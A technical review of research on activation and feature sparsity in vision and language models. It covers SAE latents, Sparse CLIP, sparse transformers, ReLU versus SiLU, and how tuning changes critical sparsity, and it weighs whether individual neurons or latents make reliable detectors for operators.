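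Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at the two ends of their range, above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that acts only through its negative activations, because its gate is open only then. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

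The separation also affects how to read the 90% estimate, which counts poles. A neuron whose positive and negative sides each have one clear function would count as two successes, even if the functions are unrelated. An operator has to choose a side before using such a neuron as an alarm.

A pole can contribute a single concept and still be a poor detector. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron contributes just one, but it does so both in texts about hacking and in texts about the Bible. Someone using it to monitor for password cracking would get false alarms from the Gospel prompts, even though its effect on the output is clear.

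In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) directly tested how well neurons detect harmful text. They chose neurons based on the texts that activate them and what they contribute to the output, without training a dictionary or using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data.

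## How does the training objective change feature sparsity across model families?

An operator choosing among several models might prefer the one with the sparsest features. Colin and colleagues compared six image models trained with five different objectives. Whether sparsity explains their results depends on how one measures it.

All six are vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labels to identify what a photograph shows. CLIP learned to pick out each image's caption, while SigLIP learned to classify each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. DINOv2 learned, without labels or captions, to give matching outputs for different views of the same image. DINOv3 adds a term to this objective that promotes local features, which respond to a particular part of the image.

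### Where does a feature fire, and what does it represent?

Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on the final representation of each model and tested the latents that mattered most for classifying 559 photographs. For each latent, participants saw an artificial image designed to activate it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it fired in those photographs. In the first task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the latent would fire. In the second, they wrote a short description of what the latent represented and rated their confidence.

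A click on the new photograph scores 100 at the hottest point of its heatmap, 50 at a point of average heat, and 0 at the coldest point. Descriptions get two scores. Plausibility measures how well a description matches the relevant parts of the nine photographs, as judged by a CLIP model, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions are. The table gives each model's median scores from 377 participants, along with two facts about its SAE.

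| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location score | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility (chance is 0.19) | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |
| Variance explained by the SAE | 71.5% | 71.5% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 72.6% | 89.6% |
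| Latents recovered in a second SAE | 64.6% | 80.4% | 83.7% | 50.7% | 50.1% | 76.6% |

ViT-B scored higher than all four newer models of the same size on location, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's latents but located them least accurately, so impressions of interpretability can mislead. DINOv2's latents were also the most likely to reappear in a second SAE (counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match), so a model can score well on recovery and badly on interpretability.

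The comparison may favour the supervised models because Colin and colleagues chose latents for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs, which is close to what those models had learned to do. The ranking also depends partly on the kind of heatmap used. When they rescored the same clicks with a different kind, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The models differ in their training data as well as their objectives, so the study can't show that the objective alone caused the gap.

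### The choice of measure decides the finding

Every SAE was a TopK SAE with 38 active features per input, so all six codes are equally sparse by L0. L0 therefore can't explain any difference between the models.

All six models have the same budget of 38 active latents per patch, but they differ on other measures of sparsity. ViT-S has a dictionary of 3,840 latents and the other models have 7,680, so the average latent fires on 1% of patches in ViT-S and 0.5% in the rest. ViT-S is the least sparse of the six by average firing frequency, yet it came second on location and first on plausibility. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches instead of 196, which gives it 9,728 activations per image instead of 7,448. It is the least sparse by activations per image, and it has the lowest location score.

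Another way to measure sparsity is to fix reconstruction quality and let L0 vary. With 38 active latents, the SAE explains 90% of the variance in SigLIP but only 72% in ViT-B, so SigLIP would probably need fewer latents to reach the same quality. It would then count as sparser than ViT-B, although its latents are harder to interpret. Across the six models, explained variance and location score have a correlation of −0.76, which suggests that models that are sparser on this measure might be less interpretable. However, the correlation isn't statistically significant with so few models, and a few very large activations could inflate the explained variance.

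Colin and colleagues instead measured how concentrated each latent's activity was within an image. They covered random parts of the image and recorded how the latent's activity changed, which produced a heatmap. They then calculated the Hoyer sparseness of each heatmap and averaged it over the latent's nine photographs and over all the latents tested in a model. Models with more concentrated heatmaps had more interpretable latents, with correlations of 0.91 for location, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement.

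The same six models could therefore support three conclusions about sparsity. It is irrelevant if it means L0, possibly harmful if it means the number of latents needed for a given reconstruction, and strongly helpful if it means concentration within an image.

### How far does the correlation go?

The paper calls these three figures rank correlations, but they are probably ordinary Pearson correlations. With six models and no ties, the possible rank correlations are 2/35 apart, so the highest are 1, 0.94, 0.89 and 0.83, and none of the three figures matches any of these.

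With only six models, the correlations are also imprecise. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.38 to 0.99 for location and 0.03 to 0.98 for agreement. Colin and colleagues compared eleven properties of the models with the three interpretability scores, and one or two of the 33 correlations could easily look significant by chance. Models that group objects into broad categories as people do also had more interpretable latents, with correlations of about 0.85, almost as high as those for concentration. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models are too few to separate the two explanations.

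One might suspect that the scoring of clicks favours concentrated heatmaps, but it does the opposite. Suppose that a heatmap is so concentrated that 90% of its points are cooler than average. Random clicks on those points score 25 on average, and random clicks on the other 10% score 75, so the overall average is

$$0.9\times25+0.1\times75=30$$

Random clicks would average 50 on a diffuse heatmap where half the points are cooler than average. Participants therefore did better on concentrated heatmaps despite a small disadvantage.

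The hints are a more serious problem. Participants learned what a latent responds to from its heatmaps, and a concentrated heatmap is a clearer hint than one that covers the whole picture. Some latents may have scored low because heatmaps explain them poorly. For example, a latent for foggy scenes might detect fog well but score low because it fires everywhere in a foggy photograph.

Hoyer sparseness within an image also says nothing about how many images activate the latent. Take two latents in a model with 196 patches per image:

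| | Patches active when it fires | Hoyer sparseness within an image | Share of images | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent F | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Latent G | 196 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

An alarm based on a feature's highest value in each image would go off on every image for F and on 1% of images for G, even though F is perfectly concentrated and G is as diffuse as possible. An operator looking for a rare kind of scene would therefore want G.

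Hoyer sparseness also doesn't measure whether a heatmap's active points are next to each other, since shuffling the points doesn't change its value. Colin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the heatmaps compress, because grouped activity compresses better than scattered activity. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to score higher, but the correlation was significant only for agreement.

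### A pattern between models can reverse within one

An operator has usually already settled on a model and needs to choose a latent from it. As with dictionaries, a pattern between the averages of several models need not hold within any of them. Here are three imaginary models with three latents each:

| | First latent | Second latent | Third latent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: Hoyer sparseness | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
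| Model 1: location score | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Model 2: Hoyer sparseness | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model 2: location score | 83 | 78 | 73 | 78 |
| Model 3: Hoyer sparseness | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Model 3: location score | 91 | 86 | 81 | 86 |

Average concentration and average score have a correlation of 1 across the three models, but concentration and score have a correlation of −1 among the latents within each model. The averages correctly suggest choosing Model 3, but an operator who then picked its most concentrated latent would get the one that scores 81 and miss the one that scores 91. Something like this could happen if a model's most concentrated latents respond to details too small for people to recognise.

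Colin and colleagues don't report the correlation within any of their models. It could be roughly estimated from their data, since each latent has both heatmaps and clicks. But they deliberately tested many latents with an average of only about one to three trials each. That works well for comparing models, but it makes each latent's score very noisy, which would weaken any correlation within a model. Earlier comparisons within single models found little or no advantage for sparser units, but they were based on counts of active values, not on concentration within an image.

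### Image models with sparsity built in

Training similar models with and without sparsity tests its effect more directly than comparing existing models, which also differ in other ways.

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, changed CLIP's training in two ways. They set negative values in the final representation to zero, and they made that representation 72 times as wide, with 55,296 units. They added no sparsity penalty, because CLIP's own objective is enough. CLIP learns to make the representations of an image and the wrong caption dissimilar, which means making this sum small relative to their lengths:

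$$u\cdot v=\sum_j u_j v_j$$

When no value is negative, the terms in the dot product of an image and a caption can't cancel each other. The dot product is zero only if the image and caption have no active units in common, which encourages the model to use different units for different subjects.

In small trial runs, letting sparsity develop gradually worked better than an L1 penalty or a TopK limit of 512. Those methods sharply cut the number of active units at the start of training, and the resulting models classified images less accurately. Qin and colleagues think the gradual approach gives the model more freedom to learn.

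They then trained two large models, the second slightly sparser than the first, and compared their units with the latents of two public SAEs for ordinary CLIP models. Their clarity score is the average similarity between all the images that activate a unit, not just the top 20.

| | L0 on ImageNet | Clarity on ImageNet | L0 on web images | Clarity on web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the whole dataset | – | 0.485 | – | 0.422 |
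| Prisma SAE | 916 | 0.519 | 1,008 | 0.509 |
| Daujotas SAE | over 10,000 | 0.521 | over 10,000 | 0.450 |
| Sparse CLIP | 469 | 0.549 | 386 | 0.542 |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 344 | 0.559 | 281 | 0.557 |

The Sparse CLIP units have lower L0 and higher clarity than either SAE. But this version of clarity partly depends on how often a unit fires, since a unit that fired on every image would score no better than the baseline. Latents in the Prisma SAE fire on about 2.8% of ImageNet images on average, versus about 0.6% for units in the sparser model, so the SAE's latents cover more varied images. Firing frequency doesn't fully determine clarity, though, because the two SAEs have almost the same clarity on ImageNet despite a more than tenfold difference in L0.

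The Prisma SAE also uses activations from a smaller CLIP model than the one Qin and colleagues trained. An SAE trained on their own dense baseline would have been a better comparison, but they don't report one. The results show that built-in sparsity can produce fairly clear units, but not that it works better than an SAE on the same model.

The sparse models did about as well as the dense baseline in classification. Across six general tests, the first sparse model averaged 75.6%, while the sparser one and the baseline both averaged 75.1%. The sparse models did worse at matching photographs with captions. The dense model ranked the right photograph first for 45.5% of captions, compared with 43.7% for the first sparse model and 41.8% for the sparser one. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, whereas captions often mention several things.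 If so, a monitor built on these models might miss a small object in the background. The wider representation also adds 14% more parameters to the image part of the model and uses much more memory during training.

Most of the units respond to both images and text, which makes them easier to name. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the model and looked at which ones activated each unit most. They also tracked the units through training and found that some changed meaning completely. One unit responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham. If an operator chose a unit to monitor from an early version of the model, the same unit could detect something different in a later version.

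### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) built sparsity into the neurons of a small five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons in its MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token separately), but only the eight with the highest activations can fire on any token. The average neuron can therefore fire on at most 0.1% of tokens.

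They gave 100 neurons in each of four models a detection score, using 20 new passages per neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Dense, same prediction error | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The second row is the most useful comparison because the two models have the same number of neurons and the same training data. Increasing width alone raised the score by about 0.10, and limiting the model to eight active neurons raised it by another 0.20. This comparison is stronger evidence that sparsity affects the score than a correlation across models that differ in many ways.

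The price is size. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense model to predict text equally well. Tightening the limit further down is cheaper. Across the 35 models they trained, prediction error approximately followed

$$\mathcal{L}=1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,k^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256 and $k$ is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, reducing $k$ from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide would cancel the increase. But the interpretability scores cover only one sparse model. They don't show whether a limit of 64 would give nearly the same benefit, or whether the result would hold in a model trained on more than children's stories.

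Like other detection scores, this one provides little information about misses. Part of the gain may also come from the choice of passages. The active passages include some weaker activations, and a dense neuron probably has far more of these than a neuron that fires only when it is among the top eight.

The model can also be used to test SAEs, because its neurons are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one layer, with 8,192 latents and a budget of eight active latents, so a perfect SAE could have found the direction that each neuron contributes. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and the closest latent's was only 0.465. It was 0.709 for a transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. At least in this model, adding an SAE after training is therefore a poor substitute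 for building in sparse units, even when the SAE has the right L0.

They also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", words like "again" and expressions of time. The two layers compute nearly the same function, so whether a single neuron has a clear meaning depends on how the network stores the function as well as on what it has learned.

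Developers can also make a model's weights sparse instead of its activations. In a weight-sparse model, most connections between units are zero, but a unit can still be active on every input. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed non-zero weights one at a time and recorded which tokens the model then predicted differently. They had a language model write a rule for when each weight mattered, then tested the rule on new text. Two models with 98% to 99% of their weights set to zero had reliable rules for 9.6% and 15% of the remaining weights. Two dense models had reliable rules for 1.5% and 0.4% of their weights. The 9.6% and 1.5% come from models with the same architecture and training text, so that difference is the easiest to attribute to sparsity. But a rule for when a weight matters is not itself a monitor,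 and the study didn't test the units.

### Why L0 fails for most language models

Most language models have no such limit on how many neurons can be active, and their L0 depends heavily on one design choice. Older models often used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Llama and many later models use SiLU, usually in a gated layer that multiplies its output by a second signal:

$$\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0),\qquad \text{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

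For inputs of −5 and −10, ReLU outputs 0, while SiLU outputs about −0.03 and −0.0005. An alarm with a threshold of 0.1 would not go off for either function, but if we count non-zero values, the ReLU neuron is inactive and the SiLU neuron is active.

In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained the same gated models with ReLU and with SiLU. ReLU could produce zeros for more than 90% of values, whereas SiLU doesn't produce sparse activations. The ReLU models' prediction error was about 2% higher than the SiLU models' at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.5% higher at 3 billion, possibly because a ReLU neuron gets no training signal while its input is negative and can become stuck at zero.

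Much of ReLU's penalty is avoidable. Lomeli and colleagues switched randomly between ReLU and SiLU on negative inputs for most of training, then used only ReLU for the last 5%. This closed more than half the performance gap in the smaller model and nearly three-quarters of it in the larger one. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found an even smaller penalty in 1.5-billion-parameter models, where ReLU and SiLU had equal prediction error and SiLU did slightly better on other tasks.

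*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which replacing SiLU with ReLU after most of the training produced much less sparsity in gated models than in models without gates. So even the exact number of zeros depends on the layer's design and on when the developer introduces ReLU.

### Families and training objectives

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured what share of a model's activations can be removed with little loss of accuracy, so that they could compare models whose activations are not exactly zero. For each token, they kept the largest values until these made up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. If five neurons have values 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, keeping 80% of the total means keeping the first two and setting the other three,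 or 60% of the neurons, to zero. Critical sparsity is the largest share they could remove while the model kept at least 99% of its accuracy.

Before instruction tuning, critical sparsity for neurons was 50% to 74% in Gemma 3 models, 44% to 52% in Llama 3 models and 47% to 72% in Qwen2.5 models. It tended to rise with model size, so size accounts for some of the difference between families. At roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, critical sparsity was 61% for Qwen2.5 and 52% for Llama 3.1.

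Llama was also less tolerant of zeros in a different test. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) zeroed the smaller inputs to each layer's calculations and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Removing 60% of the inputs raised perplexity by 72% in Llama3-8B but only 26% in Mistral-7B and 27% in Qwen3-8B. These families differ in data, architecture and length of training, so neither study can show which of these differences makes a model tolerate more zeros.

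A fairer test of the objective compares Llama with LLaDA, which has the same architecture. Llama learned to predict the next token, while LLaDA learned to fill in masked tokens over several steps. When Szatkowski and colleagues removed activations, LLaDA lost slightly less accuracy than Llama on three shared tasks. They suggest that learning to work from incomplete text may help a model tolerate the noise this removal creates. However, this is only one pair of models, and their training data differ.

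Critical sparsity is also a poor measure of selectivity, because it describes the rows of the activation matrix. A model could reach 70% critical sparsity by using the same 30% of its neurons on every token.

### Does instruction or reinforcement training make models sparser?

Szatkowski and colleagues also measured the same models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They describe the differences as consistent across architectures, but their figures for neurons don't support that:

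| Model | Critical sparsity before | Critical sparsity after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 60.0% |
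| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7% | 68.8% |

After tuning, the larger Gemma and Llama models could work with more of their neurons set to zero, but four of the six Qwen models needed more of their neurons than before. The increases in tolerance may not mean that neurons became more selective, because models tend to tolerate more zeros on tasks they do well. A tuned model might therefore gain tolerance just by getting better at the tests.

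Reasoning training also gave mixed results. The version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length tolerated slightly more zeroed activations than the instruction-tuned version on mathematics problems, but fewer on a general knowledge test. On the knowledge test, removing activations made its answers longer, and some exceeded the length limit. A drop in critical sparsity can therefore come from the test's length limit as well as from the model's neurons.

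*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares four pairs of models of about 7 billion parameters before and after further training on mathematics with PPO, GRPO or DPO. PPO and GRPO reward good answers among those the model generates during training, while DPO teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers collected beforehand. On one set of problems, using the longest excerpts with results, kurtosis fell from 303 to 189 and from 1,270 to 920 in the two GRPO pairs, from 285 to 220 with PPO, and from 849 to 761 with DPO. But with the shortest excerpts, kurtosis rose in the PPO pair on all three sets of problems.

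Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the output of each attention or MLP block contributes through each later block, and used kurtosis to measure how unevenly those contributions were spread. Lower kurtosis here means that the model relied less on a few strong connections between blocks. A fall in kurtosis would normally mean less sparse activity, but this kurtosis wasn't calculated from the activity of neurons, so the neurons inside a block could have become more selective, less selective or neither.

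*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning also produces sparse parameter updates, leaving 68.5% to 96% of parameters unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This doesn't show that fewer neurons are active afterwards. Lowering one neuron's threshold changes a single parameter, but it could make that neuron fire on half of all tokens instead of 1%.

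Operators of language models most need to know whether individual neurons or latents fire more or less often after instruction or reinforcement training, and whether they still detect the same property. None of these studies tracked individual neurons or latents through training, so there is little evidence on either question.
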